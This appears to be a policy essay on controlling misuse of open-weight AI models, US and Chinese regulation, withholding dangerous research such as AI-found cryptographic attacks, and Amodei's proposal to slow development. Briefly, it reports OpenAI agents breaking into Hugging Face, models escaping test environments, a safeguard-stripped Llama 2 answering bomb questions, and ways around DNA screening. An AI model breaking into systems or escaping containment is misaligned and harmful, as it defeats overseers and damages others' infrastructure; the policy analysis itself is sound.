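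Chip controls also burden legitimate users. A university in Malaysia may wait for a licence that an American company's local branch doesn't need, and chip makers lose sales. In July, when members of Congress moved to add the three measures to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Cloud rental and identity checks

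Far more companies rent out chips than make them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, but many smaller firms offer the same hardware by the hour. A misuser rejected by one company can try another, so identity checks work only if nearly all rental companies do them.

The November rule partly does this for overseas data centres. Tang reports that centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia or Iran must identify their end users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that they must look for direct or indirect ownership by people in those countries. The House has also passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access more generally.

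A cloud company can use an identity check to learn who is paying, but usually not what the customer is running. To find that out, it would have to inspect customers' work, which would defeat the purpose of renting private computing power for a hospital or a bank. It can more easily see how much computing power a customer rents. Someone training a leading model stands out because they need thousands of chips for months, but someone running a finished model looks like any other business customer. Criminals can also pay with a stolen identity or through a front company, although they risk leaving a trail for investigators.

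### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of the best home graphics cards. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips, which would cost about $4,600 a day to rent at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. A criminal gang could afford that for a promising target, but a casual misuser probably wouldn't pay it. A patient user can run the model on fewer than 64 chips, but more slowly.

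This limit affects defenders too. Commey includes it in the model of substitutes by giving each group a lag, ℓ, between the publication of the weights and the group's ability to use them. A group that would otherwise find another substitute at time *T* gets the capability at whichever comes first:

time of effective access = min(*T*, ℓ)

If *T* is random with a constant rate λ, the average wait is (1 − e^(−λℓ))/λ. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.70 a year, scattered defenders who need six months (ℓ = 0.5) to find the money, hardware and staff wait about five months on average, because some find another substitute first. An adversary who can rent the chips within a week waits at most a week. Publishing a very large model may therefore give well-funded attackers a head start over small defenders, even though both can download it on the same day.

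The limit also weakens with time. Developers can distil the large model into a smaller one, or store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on fewer chips. A small model won't match Kimi K3 at everything, but it may be good enough for one narrow task. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) describes how easily people could already run small models. One of Harris's students at the University of California, Berkeley, took 15 minutes to install a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safeguards on a laptop. The model gave compelling, if not fully coherent, answers to questions about making bombs and killing people.

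Running costs are falling as well. If they fell 13-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the work that costs $4,600 today would cost about $350 in a year and less than $30 in two. The need for 64 accelerators would then only delay people with little money, perhaps by a year or two.

### Sites that host weights and companies that run them

Most people download open models from a few large sites, mainly Hugging Face. Such a site can remove a model, label it or require users to identify themselves. It has the most control before many people have a copy. Harris gives the example of GPT-4Chan, which its creator trained to imitate the hate speech on 4chan. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere.

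Removal works best against an altered model that few people know about. It would achieve less against a large model from a well-known developer, because thousands of companies would have copies and the developer could publish the weights on its own site. Removing a popular model also interrupts the work of the researchers and businesses that rely on it. A cautious hosting site could hold back a new model for a few days of testing, but it would need the developer's cooperation, because the developer could use another site.

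Casual misusers lack the hardware to run the largest open models, so they have to go through a company that hosts them, which gives hosts some influence. But if nine of the ten companies hosting a model screen requests, a misuser will look for the tenth. Misusers can also look for hosts in other countries, so rules in one country mostly protect against people who don't search very hard.

Fewer companies control card payments and app stores. Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments outside China, and Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can easily install. These companies have the most influence over businesses that sell misuse as a service, such as apps that turn a photograph of a real person into a nude. In 2025, under pressure from card processors, Civitai, a site that shares altered image models, banned models that imitate real people. Card companies and app stores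 have almost no influence over anyone who downloads free weights and runs them at home. Lawful businesses may also lose card payments because a processor wants to avoid controversy, and they may have little chance to appeal.

### The last step before harm

A restriction close to the harm works whichever model the misuser has, and even if they have none. Harris calls the things an attacker must get through "attack surfaces". For biological weapons, he names the suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids, such as DNA.

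A model can suggest a dangerous genetic sequence, but it can't make the DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to order pieces of its DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer works at a real laboratory. Most customers order harmless sequences and would notice little delay, and a virologist with a good reason to order a dangerous one can supply evidence of it. That makes DNA screening much easier to target than a model's refusals, which have to be based on a conversation.

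Screening DNA orders works only if suppliers do it consistently. Someone planning misuse could find a company that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies or use a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. A state programme could make its own DNA. Screening also doesn't help against a pathogen that someone collects from nature. It is probably most useful against novices with no laboratory network of their own, who are also the people an AI model would help most.

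Hacking has no equivalent supplier. The last barrier is the target, whose owner decides whether to install updates, keep backups and watch for intruders. Once a flaw is patched, neither criminals nor spies can exploit it, whichever model they use. But millions of owners make these decisions, and the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows how slow patching can be. Governments can pay for repairs or require them in hospitals and power companies, which costs money but doesn't take a useful tool away from anyone.

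Fraud and disinformation must finally reach their victims, and Harris lists social networks, messaging services, search engines and advertising platforms as the channels. A few very large companies run most of these channels, which makes them a plausible choke point. When Harris wrote, the companies could not accurately detect AI-generated content at scale, and stricter filters would remove more genuine posts. Platforms can instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as thousands of new accounts sending similar messages, whether or not an AI model wrote them.

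### US policy on open weights since 2024

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act, but not restrict their publication yet. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, weighs the benefits and harms of restrictions. They could slow rival countries and make biological weapons harder to build, but they could also hinder safety research and drive investment and talent abroad. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, though legal scholars disagree about this.

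Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and to focus on the models that turned out to be dangerous. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would cost money, burden small companies and achieve little if the government did it badly. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are examples of this kind of monitoring.

NTIA also warned that if other countries capable of making such models didn't restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. In 2024 this was one of several objections, but it is much more important now because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

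By December 2026 the US government had become far more involved in the release of closed models, mostly without new laws. An executive order in early June called for a voluntary system of government review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the government can receive a model up to 30 days before release, but that the White House doesn't plan to publish the rules. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the system covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, and its text rules out using the system to restrict open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models.

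*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this review is voluntary in name only. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company limited to selected partners at the government's request on 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 8 July the administration had approved a general launch. The think tank opposes the Trump administration on many issues, but the events support its main point. They also show how much more control a government has over hosted models than over published weights.

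In a separate accord from September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These pledges are also voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors' work. No Chinese developer has signed, and neither has Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model.

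Congress is considering stronger measures, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
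| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, power to block a release, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) gives an idea of the harms in question. It defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

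The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal with formal support from both parties. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. That is about three times as long as open models have recently lagged behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

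### Whether US rules would reach weights published abroad

The voluntary review doesn't reach foreign open models, because it depends on developers wanting the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The three bills would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could refuse approval to an American developer and fine it for publishing anyway. If the regulator refused approval to Moonshot, the company could still publish the weights on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese hosting site, and Americans could download them. Moonshot could get around a block under the FRONTIER Act in the same way. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could not work inside a Chinese company without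 China's permission, and an American who won damages from a foreign publisher might never collect them.

Congress could give a regulator power over American companies that distribute, host or use a foreign model. The Trump administration has considered several measures of this kind, according to Axios. One would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

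Such measures would mainly affect people who obey the law. A criminal with a copy of Kimi K3 would keep using it after a bank had stopped. The measures might also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 when American models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. They make more sense as a way to protect American businesses from a flaw or hidden behaviour in a Chinese model they depend on.

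Strict rules for American models alone could also increase demand for foreign ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, so an exemption for open models largely benefits Chinese developers. Some in the industry have the opposite worry, that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them (Fortune, 2026). Both effects could occur, with cautious companies choosing reviewed models and others choosing whatever is cheapest.

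### China's rules and its support for open release

The Chinese government may have more power over open release than any other government, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to prevent illegal content and uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

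These rules apply to services for people in China and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so publishing weights for foreigners to download doesn't by itself fall under them. A developer such as Moonshot has to comply with them for its own chatbot, and some of the training it does to comply will carry over into the weights it publishes. But the rules mainly target harmful or politically sensitive content, and a foreign user can retrain the model anyway.

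The Chinese government encourages open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source AI communities. The analyst Bresnick told Fortune (2026) that China presents itself as a responsible country that provides cheap, open models as public goods. Open models also win foreign users for Chinese companies that struggle to get enough chips to serve those users themselves.

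China could change this policy, and it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and American companies continued, the general lag would initially grow from about three months to six, the lag Raschka calculated for the best American open model. China would still have the models. The rest of the world would gain a modest extra delay but lose some of the cheapest and most capable models available.

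### Which misusers each choke point stops

The table assumes that the misuser wants to use an open model about as capable as Kimi K3 and that whoever controls each choke point uses it fully.

| Choke point | Opportunistic misuser | Criminal group | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | No effect on published models | No effect on published models | Slows training of its future models |
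| Identity checks for cloud rental | Deters many | Adds cost and a risk of being traced | Little effect if it owns chips |
| Sites that host weights | Stops people who don't search elsewhere | Little effect | No effect |
| Companies that run open models | Stops many, if most hosts screen requests | Little effect if it can rent chips | No effect |
| Cost of hardware | Stops most until a good small version appears | Causes a short delay | No effect |
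| Card payments and app stores | Stops many users of paid apps | Hurts those who sell misuse as a service | No effect |
| DNA screening | Stops most | Stops those who can't find a supplier that doesn't screen | Little effect |
| Patching | Stops attacks on patched flaws | Stops attacks on patched flaws | Stops attacks on patched flaws, but it may know of others |
| US review before release | Delays American models only | Delays American models only | Delays American models only |
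| Chinese limits on open release | Delays access to the best free models | Delays access to the best free models | Delays states other than China |

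## What follows for withholding research

A developer can keep a model's weights secret for as long as its security holds, because nobody can deduce billions of numbers. A research result, such as a way to break a code, is harder to keep secret. Other people can discover it without copying anything, and knowing that it exists shows them where to look. The claim that withholding achieves little is therefore more plausible for research than for models, but it is still wrong when defenders can use the time that secrecy gives them.

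### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, the company and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", after the practice of warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied that attackers will find a weakness anyway and that defenders need to study it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that either argument applies to AI research, and set out the factors that determine whether it does.

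How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from each other, and whether they could use it. It helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", among people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. That may exclude both a state laboratory that doesn't need the paper and a casual criminal who can't understand it. Who falls in the zone also depends on what the researcher publishes. An idea helps strong teams that had just missed it, while code helps people who couldn't have written it themselves.

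The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get it into use. For software flaws, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also find many such flaws by themselves, so Shevlane and Dafoe accept the case for publishing them once the software maker has had time to prepare a patch. That case looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because AI models report flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can repair them.

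Publication helps defenders much less when the hazard is biological. A paper that explains how to make a virus may be of very little use to them, because some viruses are extremely hard to vaccinate against. There was still no vaccine for HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Even a successful vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Flaws in locks are also hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

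Knowing how an attack works doesn't always help with defence. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is no use to someone building a bomb shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, because much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They considered only security, so a paper that reduces security could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

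### Three discoveries from 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

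Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme from the competition the next day, according to a brief on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*. The private notice probably helped them decide so quickly. No one was using HAWK yet, so criminals had no systems to use the attack on, and publishing it kept a weak design out of use.

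The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a set of short logical conditions. It held that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, and hundreds of later results relied on it. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted it. Both companies date the core discovery to 16 October, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

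Publishing the refutation created no evident security risk. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Anthropic's algorithm beats that approach only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. OpenAI still planned the release with some care, asking outside experts to organise groups to study this result and two others. They recommended three different release strategies, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Publication norms have broadened since GPT-2, when the debate was about misuse. OpenAI's plan for these results is meant to help scientists absorb work that machines produce faster than people can read it.

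The third discovery was dangerous. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

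Anthropic had asked in July how researchers should react if a model broke a system that people were using. The companies answered by publishing the warning and keeping the method secret. This makes sense because defenders can install the new standards without knowing how the attack works, whereas a software maintainer usually has to see a flaw to fix it.

The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the finding or knowing which systems to replace first. The official notices of 2 December gave them little help. Three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

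The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to these cases, leaving out the Exponential Time Hypothesis because it offers attackers nothing.

| | Flaw in one program | Method for making a virus | Attack on HAWK | Weakness in deployed cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Rarely, outside state programmes | Probably, but they would have no target | Probably, once they have comparable models |
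| Do defenders need the details? | Yes, to write a patch | Sometimes, to develop a vaccine or test | Yes, to judge the design | Mostly not, because a replacement exists |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually | Often not | Yes, not adopting the scheme | Yes, the post-quantum standards |
| How quickly can people apply it? | Days to years | Years | At once | Months to years |

Replacing the cryptography also does not protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can still decrypt them after finding the weakness.

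### How long a secret lasts

One of HAWK's designers told Leiden University that three or four attacks had come very close before Claude's, and a researcher who had worked on one of them thought only a modest step was missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, but leaves open whether that person already knew of Claude's attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, adds that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. When the tools and earlier work behind a discovery are already public, withholding the last step may gain only a little time.

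If two companies find the same thing, that suggests a third could, but it is weak evidence of how soon. Suppose the second company reached a result two months after the first, and that further discoveries come at random at a constant rate. That single gap is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from about two weeks to more than six years. For the cryptographic weaknesses, outsiders don't know how long the gap was, because the companies withheld the dates.

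Anthropic and OpenAI may also have succeeded at around the same time because their models reached the necessary skill together. If so, how long the secret lasts depends mainly on when other developers' models reach the same skill. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail in this kind of mathematics, but the lag is probably longer than the four to seven months seen in cybersecurity, because the companies made their discoveries with unreleased models. A state with its own mathematicians might be able to make the discoveries without a model.

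News of a discovery can help others make it sooner. The December statement doesn't name the algorithm, but it rules out the post-quantum standards, which narrows the search. Other teams also learn from it that their effort will succeed. But the companies could hardly persuade thousands of organisations to replace their cryptography without saying why.

Invented rates can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose outsiders would find the weakness at a combined rate of 0.5 a year if they had heard nothing, and 2 a year after an announcement. If defenders need *t* years to replace the weak system, the chance that nobody else finds the weakness before then is e^(−rate × *t*).

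| Policy | Discovery rate per year | Time to replace the system | Chance the secret lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.5 | 3 years | 22% |
| Announce, and defenders hurry | 2 | 7 months | 31% |
| Announce, and defenders are slow | 2 | 2 years | 2% |

An announcement improves the odds only if it shortens the repair by a larger factor than it speeds up discovery. In the second row, the rate of discovery rises fourfold but the repair takes about a fifth of the time, so the announcement helps. The same announcement could protect a bank that speeds up its repair while leaving a small hospital that can't do so more exposed.

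An AI company that withholds a result must also guard the model that found it, because the model can probably find it again. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Those tokens would cost $700 at an assumed price of $50 per million, not counting any failed attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

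The two companies endorse a warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point supports looking for weaknesses, which the companies did, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the methods, which they did not do.

### The unilateralist's curse

Once several groups have a result, it stays secret only if every group decides not to publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why this leads to too much publication even when every group means well. Each group estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic. If publishing would do more harm than good, the result still gets published if a single group mistakenly concludes the opposite.

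If *N* groups each publish with probability *p*, and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten groups and a probability of 5 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With three groups it is 14 per cent, and with 20 it is 64 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, each of the ten groups would have to cut its own probability to about 0.5 per cent.

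Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of the groups' errors. Each group's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group will wrongly judge publication worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent.

GPT-2 followed the same pattern. Two students released their copy, while several other groups kept theirs private. The case illustrates how one group's decision to release can override the others' decisions to withhold, though it does not show that the students were wrong to release theirs.

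An older example, with much higher stakes, comes from the late 1970s, when the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known this at the time. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that exposing it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

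Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group that could act alone makes itself less likely to do so. Groups can share their reasons before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before it publishes. In one version of the model, where estimates start from a neutral expectation, two groups should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four groups should each require at least 1. Groups can also agree to follow a rule or a vote. In a simulation with five groups, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value in advance.

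Such deference can also suppress things the public ought to know. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, because rational ones can allow for it.

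These objections are good reasons to keep the principle narrow. An agreement to withhold working attacks needn't cover evidence of misconduct by a company or government. The agreement should also not give every member a veto, because that would create the opposite bias, towards withholding too much. If ten laboratories all had to agree before anyone could warn the public, one overcautious laboratory could block a warning that the other nine thought necessary.

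### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers who publish something dangerous can say that another group would soon have done so anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is sensible if other groups are likely to ask it too, but less so if a rival is certain to publish tomorrow, because withholding the work would then prevent almost nothing.

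The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He judged acts largely by their consequences and had little patience with people who refuse to take part in something only to stay morally pure. He was willing to accept the excuse if an act changed nothing. But an act often changes more than the person making the excuse admits, and publishing research can make a difference in at least three ways.

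Publishing an attack can add harm even if another group would soon publish it anyway, because attackers can use it sooner. Suppose a published attack would allow 100 break-ins a month until defenders finish a repair, which will take four months from today. Publishing now would lead to about 400 break-ins. If the group that found the attack withholds it and another group publishes it in three months, there will be about 100. Withholding it therefore prevents about 300 break-ins, provided that defenders already know enough to start work on the repair.

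Publication can also weaken the norm of waiting for a fix. Glover counted an act's influence on other people among its effects. A laboratory that publishes a working attack before the flaw is fixed gives its competitors an example to cite, and makes those that still wait look foolish or self-important. Restraint also sets an example, as OpenAI argued about GPT-2.

Finally, the researcher may be wrong about the others. If each of the ten groups has a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of any group's nine rivals will publish is only 37 per cent. A group that publishes because it expects someone else to do so therefore raises the chance of publication from 37 to 100 per cent. The prediction comes true if all ten groups act on it.

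Glover also considered harms to which many people each contribute a tiny amount. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, he can say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm.

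The example fits research that becomes dangerous only when combined with other work. Even if no single paper explains how to carry out an attack, a model that combines known tools well, as Claude did with HAWK, can assemble the pieces. A researcher can't reasonably withhold every paper that might one day supply a piece, since that would stop most useful science. Glover's reasoning applies better to papers whose main use would be to fill a known gap in a weapon.

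### Restraint that can still work

An embargo tied to a repair succeeds if the result stays secret until the repair is finished. HAWK's designers had four to eight weeks' notice, which was enough because they only had to judge the attack and withdraw. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their critical systems before the rest, but they haven't announced a date or milestone for publishing their methods.

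An embargo that keeps an attack method secret while the weakness is repaired should probably have an end date. Without one, the secrecy could continue for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as a company's commercial advantage or a spy agency's wish to use the weakness. The embargo should also end early if attackers start using the method or another group publishes it, because defenders may then need the details to recognise an attack.

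For a result about a dangerous virus, there may be no fix to wait for, so an embargo could last indefinitely. The excuse that someone else will publish is also weaker, since repeating the work may take a specialised laboratory as well as a good idea. Even if secrecy only delays the danger by five years, that is still a considerable benefit.

Disclosure to defenders works best when they are few, can act on the information and can keep it to themselves. HAWK had a small team of designers. For deployed cryptography, almost everyone is a defender, so the companies warned everyone and gave the details to the US government. Telling the government has a drawback, because the National Security Agency protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones. For a biological result, the people to tell might be vaccine developers and the companies that screen DNA orders, who could prepare without the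 recipe being published.

The third form of restraint is agreement among the groups able to find the result. It addresses the unilateralist's curse because ten groups that follow one decision create one chance of a mistake instead of ten. In 1974, for example, a large group of American biologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that is especially easy to misuse.

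AI companies would find such an agreement harder to maintain, because the number of groups able to make a given discovery grows as models improve. Three laboratories can settle the terms in a meeting, but once an open-weight model can find the same result, so can anyone with enough hardware, and most of those people will never have heard of the agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in December that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Any agreement between the two companies about their cryptographic methods can last only until a developer outside it catches up.

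## What follows for slowing development

Companies that agree to slow AI development face much the same problem as companies that agree to keep a discovery secret. If others continue at full speed, they eventually catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown anyway on 12 September 2026, but tied its length to American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

### Amodei's proposal

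Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the leading companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask them to stop training. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that companies had been progressing much faster since about the summer because they were using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

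When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

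Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Amodei prefers checkpoints tied to what a model can do over limits on computing power, which he thinks companies could get around more easily. For example, if a model could break out of the isolated environments in which developers usually test it, the company would need certified evidence that it behaves as intended before releasing it.

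Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He expects Chinese developers to take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and thinks that if they got away with it, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants to widen democracies' lead by denying China advanced chips and cracking down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of weights.

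In July, in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry about China was that its government would have the most powerful models, and he thought publishing the weights was irrelevant to that worry.

### The replies

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed on social media the same day that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman also promised to let in independent evaluators (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), but he didn't say how much OpenAI would slow down or when. His colleague Jakub Pachocki had already written that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Jensen Huang, the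 chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed with the calls for a slowdown.

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay, and House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bessent also objected. Amodei would also reject a slowdown long enough to lose the lead, so he and these critics disagree mainly about whether the lead is large enough to allow any slowdown. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

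The essay was also unpopular in China. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported criticism of the measures aimed at Chinese developers. In December, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the Chinese government, rejected a slowdown.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. A limit on everyone's speed could protect the leading company, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the rules.

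### What Anthropic has slowed so far

On 30 November Amodei followed the essay with a proposal for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Among other measures, he wants a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company has also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

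These measures would gain little time if the AI Futures Project's median forecasts are right. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these forecasts, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

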